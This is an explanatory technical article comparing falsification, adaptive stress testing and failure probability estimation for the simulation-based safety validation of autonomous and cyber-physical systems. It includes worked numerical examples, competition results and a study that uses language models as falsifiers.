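# Falsification and adaptive stress testing compared with failure probability estimation

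## What are the three tasks, and what does each one return?

Safety validation checks, usually in simulation, whether a system will behave safely in the conditions it meets in use. It applies to systems that act over time in an uncertain world, such as self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance software, ship autopilots and robots, many of which now contain neural networks. Engineers want to know how the system can fail, so that they can repair it, and how often it will fail, so that someone can decide whether to put it into service. Falsification and adaptive stress testing search for failures, while failure probability estimation measures how common they are.

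*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual division of the field into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. (A cyber-physical system is software that controls something physical.) All three tasks start from the same set-up.

### The set-up

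The system under test is the controller, planner or model whose safety is being evaluated. It runs inside a simulator, which also models its surroundings. At each time step the system receives an observation and selects an action, and the surroundings change in response.

Anything uncertain enters the simulation as a disturbance. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for any random quantity that can influence the environment, such as wind strength or the movements of pedestrians and other vehicles. Errors in the system's own sensors also count. A run lasts many time steps, so the tester has to supply a sequence of disturbances, written x.

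One example is the crosswalk test in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023), in which a simulated car approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the road. The disturbance at each time step consists of six numbers: two for the error in the pedestrian's perceived position, two for the error in the perceived velocity, and two for the pedestrian's actual acceleration. The car stops and the pedestrian crosses safely when all the noise is zero, and the test examines what happens at other values.

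Corso and colleagues hold the system and its surroundings fixed, so that the disturbances alone determine the run. Then s = f(x), where s is the trajectory of states that the simulator produces from the disturbance sequence x. All the randomness in the test is therefore in x, and an engineer who has found a failing sequence can replay the failure. If the system itself makes random choices, the tester can treat those as disturbances too. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) do this in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, where parts of the disturbance act on the observation, the system's choice of action, and the way the state changes.

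The disturbance model, p(x), is a probability distribution over sequences of disturbances, with higher density for sequences that are more likely in operation. Engineers build it from recorded data or expert judgement. In the crosswalk test, it is a set of normal distributions centred on zero, with a smaller variance for the pedestrian's sideways acceleration than for the other five numbers.

The specification, written ψ, states precisely what the system must do or avoid, and a failure is any run that violates it. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Testers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about signals over time, because a program can then check each run automatically. It must also be possible for a single run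 to violate the specification. "The car never hits anyone" meets this requirement because one collision violates it. "The car eventually arrives" needs a deadline, such as 100 seconds, because without one the car might always arrive later.

### What a black box allows

Most of the methods compared here treat the system as a black box. Corso and colleagues use the term for a system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A large neural network can be too complex in this sense even when its developer has all the weights. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) adds deliberate concealment for commercial reasons. Different firms supply the parts of a modern ship, and a supplier can hide how its part works by sharing only a compiled simulation model, which others can run but cannot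 read.

The tester of a black box can choose x, run the simulator and observe the output. Lee and colleagues describe a version of their search for cases where the tester can control even less. It requires control of only the seed of the simulator's random number generator, without access to the simulator's internal state.

Formal verification, which works from an explicit mathematical model, can sometimes prove that no permitted disturbance leads to a failure. Black-box testing cannot prove this for a system with continuous disturbances, because a finite number of runs always leaves some disturbance sequences untried. Simulator runs also take up most of the computation in black-box testing, and much of the literature is about getting more out of fewer runs.

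### Three problems with the same ingredients

**Falsification** is the search for any disturbance sequence that makes the system violate its specification:

find x such that f(x) violates ψ.

The disturbance model p(x) does not appear in this problem. A falsifier needs to know only which disturbances are permitted. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate this with a simulated automatic transmission. The input is the throttle, which may take any value from 0 to 100 at each moment of a 30-second run. The specification requires that the vehicle always stay under 120 km/h or that the engine always stay under 4,500 revolutions per minute. To falsify it, the search must find a throttle schedule that breaks both limits in one run. How often a real driver would press the pedal in that way plays no part. (The "probabilistic"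 in the title refers to the random steps of the search.)

**Most-likely-failure analysis** adds the disturbance model:

maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) violates ψ.

Lee and colleagues point out that in many domains a tester can almost always reach a failure if the disturbances may be as extreme as the tester likes. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane so late that no driver, human or automatic, could avoid the crash. A search that returns this crash solves the falsification problem, but the engineers learn little about their own system. Adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues developed, therefore looks for the most likely failure. A learning or tree-search agent chooses the disturbances and is rewarded for reaching a failure through likely ones. Some authors, including Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, classify adaptive stress testing as falsification,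 although the two tasks have different formulas and return different answers.

**Failure probability estimation** computes the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model is a failure:

P_fail = E[ 1{f(x) violates ψ} ], with x drawn from p(x).

The term in curly brackets is an indicator that equals 1 when the run fails and 0 when it does not, so its expected value is the long-run share of failing runs. The obvious way to estimate this share is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing many sequences from p(x), running them all and counting the failures. When failures are rare, this takes a very large number of runs. Delecki and colleagues say it could take billions for a failure probability near one in a billion. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws failures more often than they would occur under p(x), then corrects for the oversampling.

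### A one-number example

Suppose a run contains a single disturbance, x, and the disturbance model is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails whenever x is at least 4. We can work out every answer to this problem exactly, without a simulator, and compare it with what a method returns.

| Task | Possible answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
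| Falsification | x = 6.3 | a failing run |
| Most-likely-failure analysis | x = 4, density 0.000134 | a failing run with its density |
| Failure probability estimation | 3.17 in 100,000 | a probability |

The 6.3 is arbitrary. A falsifier could equally well return 4.1 or 5, because the problem does not rank failures. The tool that Abbas and colleagues built can also keep searching after it finds a first failure, looking for the run with the lowest robustness. Robustness measures how far a run is from violating the specification, and it is negative once the run violates it. In the example, continuing the search would move the answer further beyond 4.

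Most-likely-failure analysis has one correct answer here, 4. The bell curve falls steadily to the right of its centre, so the smallest failing value has the highest density. The density at 4 is about 140,000 times the density at 6.3.

That density is not the probability of the run. Under a continuous distribution, every exact value of x has probability zero, and a density must be multiplied by a width to give a probability. The density also depends on the unit of measurement. If the engineer recorded x in tenths of a unit, the value 4 would become 40 and its density would drop from 0.000134 to 0.0000134, with no change in the system. Densities can still rank runs under one disturbance model, which is all the maximisation needs.

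Only estimation returns a frequency. The figure of 3.17 in 100,000 amounts to about one failure in 31,600 runs, and its practical meaning depends on what a run represents. If each run represents one encounter between two aircraft, the figure is a probability per encounter, and converting it to failures per flight hour also requires the number of encounters per flight hour.

The three answers also differ in how much they depend on the disturbance model. Suppose the engineers misjudged the noise and its standard deviation is really 1.1. The run at 6.3 still fails, and 4 is still the most likely failure, but the failure probability rises to about 13.8 in 100,000, more than four times the earlier figure. In more complex problems, an error in p(x) can also change the most likely failure, but an estimated probability is affected by every error in the tail of the model.

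### The failure distribution

One further object connects the three tasks. Take the disturbance model, discard every run that does not fail, and rescale what remains so that it sums to one. The result is the failure distribution:

p(x | failure) = p(x) · 1{f(x) violates ψ} / P_fail.

The failure distribution describes what failures look like when they happen in operation. A falsifier returns any point where this distribution is above zero. A most-likely-failure search returns the point where it is highest. An estimator returns the denominator in the distribution's formula, P_fail, and Delecki and colleagues define failure probability estimation as the problem of estimating that denominator.

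In the example, the failure distribution is zero below 4, and from 4 upwards it is the tail of the bell curve scaled up about 31,600 times. Half of all failures lie between 4 and roughly 4.16, and nearly nine in ten lie below 4.5. The most likely failure, at 4, therefore happens to be close to a typical failure in this example. Only about one failure in 210,000 is as extreme as the falsifier's answer of 6.3.

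The most likely failure and the typical one are this close only because there is a single failure region. The 2023 paper by Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer contains a toy case with two regions. The disturbance is again standard normal, but failure occurs beyond 5 in either direction, so the failure distribution has two separate lumps, one in each tail. A search for the most likely failure is complete once it reaches the edge of either lump, but the failure probability, about 5.7 in 10 million, is the total for both.

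### Where the tasks came from

Falsification grew out of the study of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, as a car does when it changes gear. Researchers had first hoped to verify that such systems were safe. Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2009), in *Hybrid Systems*, explain why many turned to falsification instead. Verification is decidable only when the continuous dynamics are simple, and the best complete algorithms of the time were generally practical only up to about six dimensions. Their program could not prove a system safe, but it could search for violations in a simulated robot with more than a million discrete modes.

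Adaptive stress testing came from aviation. Lee and colleagues were part of the team validating ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They searched prototypes for the most likely near mid-air collisions in encounters involving two or three aircraft, and reported their findings to the developers.

The statistics of rare events is older than falsification or adaptive stress testing. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, traces the method to two papers from June 1949 by Herman Kahn and Gerald Goertzel, who were in a group of scientists studying how thick shields weaken neutron and gamma radiation. A particle getting through a thick shield is a rare event, like a crash for a well-designed car. They first called their technique "quota sampling", and the name "importance sampling"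 first appeared in print in 1950.

Corso and colleagues added a common notation, using the same p(x), f and ψ for all three tasks. They treat falsification and most-likely-failure analysis as closely related tasks that can use the same optimisation, path-planning and reinforcement-learning algorithms, and they use importance sampling for estimation. Anthony Corso and two of his co-authors on the survey, Robert Moss and Mykel Kochenderfer, later wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* with Sydney Katz. According to Penguin Random House's catalogue, the book places falsification and failure probability estimation together under sampling-based failure analysis, before the formal methods. A 2025 JuliaCon session based on the book, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, used one example throughout, in which two aircraft are on a collision path and observation errors can mislead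 the controller. The presenter planned to specify what counts as safe, search for rare failures, and then estimate their probability.

The survey also gives two grounds for declaring a system safe. Either people have searched the possible disturbances adequately and found no failure, or they have estimated the failure probability and found it below an acceptable threshold. An adequate search is much harder to define than an acceptable threshold.

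## How does temporal-logic falsification find a failing trajectory?

Temporal-logic falsification scores each run with a number, called its robustness, and uses an optimiser to search for a run that scores below zero, which means it failed. A pass-or-fail check would give the optimiser very little guidance, because almost every run of a well-designed system passes, and a run that came within a metre of a collision gets the same result as one in which nothing came close.

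### From a specification to a number

Many falsification tools take specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for real-valued signals such as speed or distance. The simplest statement compares a signal with a constant, as in d > 5. Engineers combine such statements with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators that refer to time. "Always ψ" requires the statement ψ to hold at every moment, and "eventually ψ" requires it to hold at some moment. "ψ₁ until ψ₂" requires ψ₁ to hold at least until ψ₂ becomes true. Each operator can carry a time window, so "always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed < 120" limits the speed only during those 20 seconds.

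*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) points out that most industrial specifications pair a trigger with a required response. In the paper's example, whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car must be moving faster than 20 km/h. In STL, this is written "always (not rpm > 4,000, or speed > 20)".

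A program computes robustness recursively, starting with the innermost statements:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| d > c | d − c |
| not ψ | the robustness of ψ with its sign reversed |
| ψ₁ and ψ₂ | the lower of the two values |
| ψ₁ or ψ₂ | the higher of the two values |
| always ψ | the lowest value of ψ in the time window |
| eventually ψ | the highest value of ψ in the time window |
| ψ₁ until ψ₂ | for each moment in the window, the lower of ψ₂'s value then and ψ₁'s lowest value up to then; the highest of these results |

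As before, a negative result means that the run violates the specification.

Suppose the requirement is "always d > 5", where d is the distance to an obstacle, and the simulator records distances of 12, 8, 6 and 9. The margins above 5 are 7, 3, 1 and 4. For an "always" requirement, the robustness is the lowest margin, which is 1 here. The run would still pass if every reading dropped by less than 1. If the third reading had been 4, the robustness would have been −1 and the run would have failed. For "eventually d > 5", the robustness is the highest margin, which is 7 for the original trace.

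The score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, so a trace of 6, 6, 6, 6 also scores 1, although the system stays near the limit for the whole run.

### When one signal hides another

The aircraft separation rule from the previous section shows a more troublesome effect. In STL, the rule is "always not (h < 500 and v < 100)", where h and v are the horizontal and vertical separation in feet. By the rules in the table, the robustness at any one moment is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100.

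Suppose the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 20 feet apart vertically. The two margins are 1,500 and −80, so the robustness is 1,500. If the vertical separation is instead 900 feet, the margins are 1,500 and 800, and the robustness is still 1,500. In the first situation the aircraft are almost level and only have to close the horizontal gap to violate the rule, yet the robustness would not improve when an optimiser brought them to the same altitude.

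Horizontal separation dominates because its values are larger. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem, and their engine example shows that it can arise from the choice of units alone. The rpm margin can run into the thousands while the speed margin stays in the tens. If an engineer recorded engine speed in revolutions per hour, the threshold of 4,000 rpm would become 240,000 and the imbalance would be 60 times as large, although the same runs would fail.

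Rescaling every signal to a common range helps, but Corso and colleagues note that the tester may not know the ranges in advance. Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the two margins. Their algorithm treats each part of the formula as a slot machine with an unknown payout. It repeatedly picks one part, tries to lower the robustness of that part alone, and gradually favours the part where it makes more progress relative to that part's scale. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to this method.

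Signals that take only a few values, such as the current gear of a gearbox, cause a separate difficulty. The robustness of a rule about gears can stay constant across a wide range of inputs and then jump. Where it is constant, it gives the optimiser no indication of which direction to search.

### The search loop

The automatic transmission from the previous section is also the most common test case for falsifiers. Its specification AT1 requires the car to stay below 120 during the first 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through one search on it, and the steps are the same in most tools:

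1. **Describe the input with a few numbers.** A throttle schedule is a continuous curve, which an optimiser cannot search directly. The tool sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced control points over 50 seconds, sets the brake at three, and interpolates between them. An input is then a list of ten numbers, with the throttle between 0 and 100 and the brake between 0 and 325.
2. **Simulate** the car with that input.
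3. **Compute the robustness**, which for AT1 is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
4. **Pass the result to an optimiser**, which proposes the next ten numbers.
5. **Stop** when the robustness falls below zero or the budget of simulations runs out.

A small difference in speed can separate a passing trajectory from a failing one. With full throttle at the first three control points, none afterwards and no braking, the car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, and the robustness is 0.42. The simulated driver starts to release the pedal at about 17 seconds, just early enough to pass. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.21, so the search has found a failing trajectory.

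*PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python toolbox built around this loop. The toolbox, also written Ψ-TaLiRo, is the successor to S-TaLiRo, a widely used Matlab toolbox. The user supplies the system, the specification, the permitted input intervals and an optimiser. The search can stop at the first negative robustness value or, in minimisation mode, use its whole budget to look for lower values.

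The control-point step works well for inputs that a tester can set freely, such as a pedal position or a gust of wind, but poorly for camera images. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) argue that a tester cannot choose a self-driving car's images one by one, because each image depends on where the car has already gone. They instead search over descriptions of the environment, such as where the obstacles are, and let the simulator generate the images.

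### How optimisers choose the next input

The minima and maxima in the robustness rules produce a jagged function with many local low points, and a black-box simulator provides no gradients. Falsifiers therefore use optimisers that need only inputs and scores.

**Simulated annealing** takes a random walk through the permitted inputs. It always accepts a step that lowers the robustness, and it accepts a step that raises the robustness by r with probability exp(−βr), where β is a setting that normally increases during the search. At β = 1 the algorithm accepts a rise of 1 about 37% of the time, and at β = 5 less than 1% of the time. Accepting more rises early in the search lets the walk leave a local minimum that contains no failure. The two standard Matlab toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, both offer this method.

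**Evolutionary algorithms** keep a population of inputs, combine the ones with low robustness, and make random changes to the offspring. They can handle discrete choices, which many other optimisers cannot do directly. Both S-TaLiRo and Breach include a genetic algorithm. Breach also includes CMA-ES, which draws each generation from a normal distribution and reshapes that distribution around the best inputs found so far. S-TaLiRo's cross-entropy method also repeatedly refits a sampling distribution, and statisticians use the same method to estimate probabilities.

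**Bayesian optimisation** makes fuller use of past runs. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The next simulation tests an input whose predicted robustness is low or whose uncertainty is high. This helps when each simulation takes a lot of computation. But according to Corso and colleagues, Gaussian processes scale poorly to many dimensions and many data points, and Elimelech and colleagues add that complex specifications can violate the model's smoothness assumptions. Ψ-TaLiRo's entry in the annual competition uses a version of this method that searches for violations of all of a system's specifications together.

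**Tree search** divides the problem into stages. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) splits the throttle and brake ranges into two intervals each, which gives four regions for each stretch of time. The tree search selects a sequence of regions, and an ordinary optimiser searches within them. This forces the search to visit parts of the input space that a hill-climber might never reach. Other tree methods, borrowed from robot path planning, grow a tree of partial runs and extend promising branches instead of restarting from time zero. Some also reward coverage, which is how much of the space the search has visited.

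**Surrogate models** are fast approximations of the system that replace most of the slow simulations. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) trains a neural network or a decision tree on recorded runs and searches the trained model for a failure. It then tests the candidate on the real simulator, because the trained model may be wrong. If the neural-network version produces a false alarm, the tool adds a constraint that excludes it and searches again. FReaK, the strongest tool in the 2025 competition, fits a linear model in a transformed set of variables, computes the set of states that this model can reach, and solves an optimisation problem to find the model's least robust trajectory. It can start from a single random simulation.

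### The annual competition

Researchers compare these tools in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for methods that test or verify hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Besides the transmission, the benchmarks include five cars following one another, a fuel controller, an F-16 system that prevents collisions with the ground, a pacemaker, and neural-network controllers for a levitating magnet and a steam condenser. The 2025 edition added five synthetic models (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*).

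Each tool gets 10 runs per specification, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per run. The report gives the number of runs that find a failure, called the falsification rate, and the mean number of simulations those runs needed. Participants use their own computers and submit their failing inputs, and an organiser re-simulates as many as the validation software supports. Participants choose how to describe the input signals in one part of the competition, and the organisers fix the format in the other.

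The mean number of simulations needed to find a failure leaves out unsuccessful runs, so it can mislead when read alone. On one synthetic benchmark, uniform random sampling has a mean of 8 simulations because it found a failure in only one of ten runs, on the eighth simulation.

Eight tools entered the 2026 competition, and the organisers named no winner because no tool was clearly the best. FReaK did not enter. Two tools were new, CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro, which gets candidate inputs from OpenAI's GPT-5. With the fixed input format, GLLMPro falsified AT1 on its first simulation in all 10 runs. CRLFal also succeeded in every run and needed 31 simulations on average. Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded in 5 runs and needed about 1,130 simulations, and random sampling never succeeded.

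Other specifications reversed the order. On CC5, a rule that constrains the gaps between the five cars over several nested time windows, random sampling found a failure in all 10 runs, after 37 simulations on average. GLLMPro found one in 7 runs and needed about 250 simulations. No 2026 entrant found a failure of the steam condenser, although FReaK had found one in every run the year before.

### Language models as falsifiers

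In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published a more detailed study of the same idea. Their program, LLM-Falsifier, replaces the optimiser in the loop described above with a language model. The model receives a written prompt, returns one list of numbers, and then receives the result of simulating them. The prompt contains no attempts at the start and later includes the ten most recent.

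The researchers wanted to know whether a language model benefits from information that a numerical optimiser cannot use. They wrote four versions of the prompt:

- The plainest version lists the inputs by number only and reports only robustness scores.
- The next adds the specification and the names of the signals, such as "throttle" and "speed".
- A further version adds values of the output signals during each run.
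- The fullest version adds the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness score, together with the signal values at that moment. For the near miss on AT1, the prompt would report that the score came from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

On AT1, the names accounted for most of the improvement. With the plainest prompt, the small model gpt-5-nano failed in one run out of ten and needed 25 simulations on average in the others. When the prompt included the names and the specification, it succeeded in every run and needed 1.4 simulations on average. An open model's reasoning text shows it inferring from the names alone that high throttle and no braking would produce the highest speed.

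However, knowledge of pedals and engines does not explain every success. On NNx, one of the magnet specifications, gpt-5-nano found a failure on its first attempt in all ten runs, even when the prompt included neither names nor a specification. Uniform random sampling found no failures on NNx. Language models probably tend to try simple or extreme values first, and such values often cause failures. Adding the names and the specification could also hurt. On CC5, it cut gpt-5-nano's successes from ten runs to five.

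The main comparison used the larger gpt-5-mini with the fullest prompt on 21 specifications. To save money, each run was limited to 100 simulations, compared with 1,500 for the competition tools. The model ranked first on 14 specifications, counting two ties, and on six of those it needed only one simulation in every run. It found no failure on four of the 21. The table shows selected results, with the number of successful runs and the mean number of simulations in those runs.

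| Specification | Random sampling | FReaK (2025) | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10; 4.8 | 10 of 10; 1.0 |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 of 10; 251.3 | 10 of 10; 6.2 | 10 of 10; 4.7 |
| AT51: after a shift into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 1 of 10; 923.0 | 10 of 10; 8.7 | 0 of 10 |
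| NN: the magnet settles near each new target | 10 of 10; 38.6 | 10 of 10; 2.0 | 1 of 10; 97.0 |
| CC4: the last two cars regularly open a gap and hold it | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10; 176.7 | 5 of 10; 58.6 |
| SC: condenser pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10; 45.1 | 0 of 10 |

The language model did best where everyday knowledge connects the input to the failure. It did badly on gear changes, where the robustness has plateaus, and on the magnet and the condenser, where the signal names help little. FReaK was more dependable, succeeding ten times out of ten on each of these six specifications. The smaller budget explains part of the gap. The choice of model may also contribute, since larger models with more reasoning generally did better in the study.

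A search that uses fewer simulations can still take longer. With gpt-5-mini, each step on the transmission took about 82 seconds, which is worthwhile if one simulation takes an hour but not if it takes a second.

### What the search does not use

Neither the definition of falsification nor any step of this procedure uses the disturbance model p(x). The robustness depends only on the trajectory, and the optimiser compares only robustness scores. Several of the optimisers draw random numbers, but from distributions that serve the search and are unrelated to how often events occur in operation.

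Low robustness therefore means that a failure is severe, not that it is likely. In the one-number example, the system fails when x reaches 4, so the robustness is 4 − x. If x may range from −10 to 10, a search in minimisation mode moves towards x = 10, where the robustness is −6. Under the standard normal disturbance model, the density there is less than a billionth of a billionth of the density at 4. Raising the upper limit to 20 would reduce the lowest robustness to −16, and lowering the limit to 3 would exclude every failure from the search. The probability of failure in operation would be 3.17 in 100,000 in all three cases.

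The competition scores measure how quickly a tool finds a failure. A falsification rate is the share of searches that succeed, and it can be 10 out of 10 whether failures fill most of the permitted range or almost none of it. Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, also estimates how much of the range fails. With the fixed input format, it found failures in all 10 runs on both AT1 and AT53, a rule about third gear, but it estimated that at most 0.06% of the range fails for AT1 and at least 84% for AT53.

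Random sampling supports that contrast: it found no failure of AT1 in ten full-length runs, but found one of AT53 after 1.5 simulations on average. But the estimates are not always reliable. For AT52, a similar rule about second gear, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero on the failing share even though all 10 of its own runs had found failures, and Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these figures in depth. Even an exact figure would weight every permitted throttle schedule equally, whereas drivers use some far more often than others.

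## How does adaptive stress testing look for the most likely failure?

Adaptive stress testing (AST) includes the disturbance model in the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) presented the first version. The simulator only needs to let the tester start and advance a run, check whether a failure has occurred, and control the random numbers.

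### The adversary's reward

AST turns the search into a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. The program acts as an adversary, and its actions are the disturbances. At each time step t it chooses a disturbance x_t, and the simulator moves from its current state s_t to the next one. The run ends when the system fails or the time limit arrives. In the full account by Lee and colleagues, the adversary can receive three kinds of reward:

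- at each step before the end, log p(x_t | s_t), the logarithm of the disturbance's density under the disturbance model;
- at the end of a failing run, a bonus R_E, which is zero or more;
- at the end of any other run, −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.

The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, while the density of a sequence is a product. The disturbance model treats the disturbances at different steps as independent once the state is known, so the density of the whole sequence is p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … up to the last step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. For example, densities of 0.2 and 0.1 multiply to 0.02, and their logarithms, −1.61 and −2.30, add up to −3.91, the logarithm of 0.02. The failing run with the highest total reward also has the highest density, because the logarithm increases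 with the density and every failing run receives the same bonus.

The size of the bonus, R_E, determines whether the adversary's best choice is to cause a failure at all. In the one-number example, the system fails when x reaches 4, so the miss distance can be 4 − x. Leaving out a constant, the total reward is −x²/2 + R_E for a failing run and −x²/2 − (4 − x) for a passing one. Without a bonus, the most likely failure scores −8. The adversary does better at x = 1, which is slightly closer to failure than x = 0 and scores −3.5. Failure becomes the better choice only when the bonus is above 4.5, and the best disturbance is then exactly 4, however large the bonus. Rarer failures need a larger bonus to offset their lower likelihood.

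A heavier penalty for passing runs has the same effect. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that testers generally set the bonus to zero and rely on the penalty alone. A tester with no measure of miss distance can use a large negative constant as the penalty, but the adversary then receives the same penalty for a near miss as for a run that came nowhere near failure. Too heavy a penalty can also be a problem in a search of limited length. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty in tests of a truck planner and generally found more collisions, but less likely ones.

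The standard reward does not depend on how severe a failure is. Once the adversary has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one, whereas the falsifiers in the previous section can keep lowering the robustness. When Moss and colleagues tested software that predicts an aircraft's flight path, they gave failing runs a higher reward for larger prediction errors, so their search ranked failures by both severity and likelihood. It produced 4,394 failures in 5,000 runs, compared with 5 for Monte Carlo sampling, although many of the failures differed only slightly. In one failure, two waypoints about 486 feet apart led the software to extend a turn about 3 nautical miles too far.

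### Tree search over random seeds

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X from the US Federal Aviation Administration as a compiled program that keeps its memory hidden between calls. This makes tree search hard, because the search has to return to an earlier point in a run and try something different.

They solved this by making random seeds the adversary's actions. A seed is the starting value of a pseudorandom number generator, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At each step the adversary supplies a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The simulator then returns the density of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. To return to an earlier moment, the search restarts the simulator and replays the seeds used up to that moment. The list of seeds used so far can therefore represent the hidden state.

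A random seed gives a disturbance drawn from p(x), so a run that uses only random seeds is an ordinary Monte Carlo run. The tree search improves on this by keeping the promising beginnings of runs and trying new continuations.

A longer version of the one-number example shows why this helps. Suppose the disturbance is now the sum of 16 smaller ones, divided by 4. If each of the 16 is standard normal, so is their sum divided by 4, and the failure probability is still 3.17 in 100,000. The system fails when the 16 disturbances add up to at least 16, and the most likely way for this to happen is that each equals 1. A Monte Carlo run must reach 16 in a single attempt. About one random seed in six gives a disturbance of 1 or more, and the tree search can keep a first seed that gave a disturbance near 1, look for a good second seed, and so on, provided the penalty for missing is steep enough to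 favor such beginnings.

The algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It repeats the following steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the beginning of the run, the algorithm follows seeds that are already in the tree. At each point it either adds a new random seed or chooses an existing one.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a sequence of seeds that is not yet in the tree, it adds that sequence as a new point.
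3. **Rollout.** It finishes the run with random seeds.
4. **Update.** It adds up the rewards and revises the average score of each seed it chose in the tree.
5. **Record.** If the run has the highest total reward so far, it saves the whole list of seeds.

In the first step, progressive widening determines whether the algorithm tries a new seed or reuses an existing one. There are so many possible seeds that if the search always tried a new one, it would never visit any point twice and would learn nothing about it. The algorithm therefore adds a seed only if the current point has fewer than kN^α seeds, where N is the number of visits to that point. With Lee and colleagues' settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a point has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

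When it chooses among existing seeds, the algorithm takes the one with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average total reward that followed from the seed and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried it. This is the upper-confidence rule. The second term favours seeds with few trials, whose averages are still unreliable. With c = 100, as in the aircraft tests, and 100 visits to the point, the term adds about 107 to a seed with four trials and about 43 to one with 25.

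The tree does not store the rollouts, and the best run will probably end in a rollout, so the algorithm has to record that run separately. Engineers can replay the saved seeds to reproduce the failure exactly.

With unlimited time, this kind of search converges on the best possible run. A search that stops earlier returns the best run it has seen, which may be a less likely failure or not a failure at all. The method also depends on runs having several steps. In the original one-number example, each run has only one disturbance, so the search has no beginning of a run to keep. A search of 2,000 runs would try only about 320 different seeds and have about a 1% chance of finding a failure, compared with about 6% for 2,000 Monte Carlo runs.

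### What deep reinforcement learning changed

Neighbouring seeds give unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot improve a disturbance by changing it slightly. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) replaced the tree with a neural network that controls the disturbances directly. At each step, the network receives the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, a training algorithm adjusts the network to make disturbances that earned more reward more likely.

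They compared the two methods at a simulated crosswalk much like the one described earlier, with six disturbance numbers for each pedestrian. The car used a simple driving model that stops for people in the road but ignores anyone on the kerb. A run earned 0 if it ended in a collision, and otherwise −10,000 minus another 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Reward, tree search | Reward, neural network |
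|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting further into the road | 491 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting further back | 1.85 million | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The neural network reached a better reward than the tree search in all three scenarios, partly because one seed determines every random number in a time step of the tree search. The tree search therefore cannot keep a good movement for one pedestrian while changing the other's, or remove the sensor noise that comes with a good movement.

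The difference in speed is smaller than the table suggests, because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number of steps for one tree search by 100 to represent the repeated searches needed for confidence in the result. A single search took about 4.9 million steps to find a collision in the first scenario, 18,500 in the second and 16 million in the third. Compared with a single search, the neural network was about 6 times faster in the first scenario and 16 times faster in the third, but 43 times slower in the second. These ratios are rough, because the tree-search figures count steps only up to the first collision, while the neural network's figures cover its whole training.

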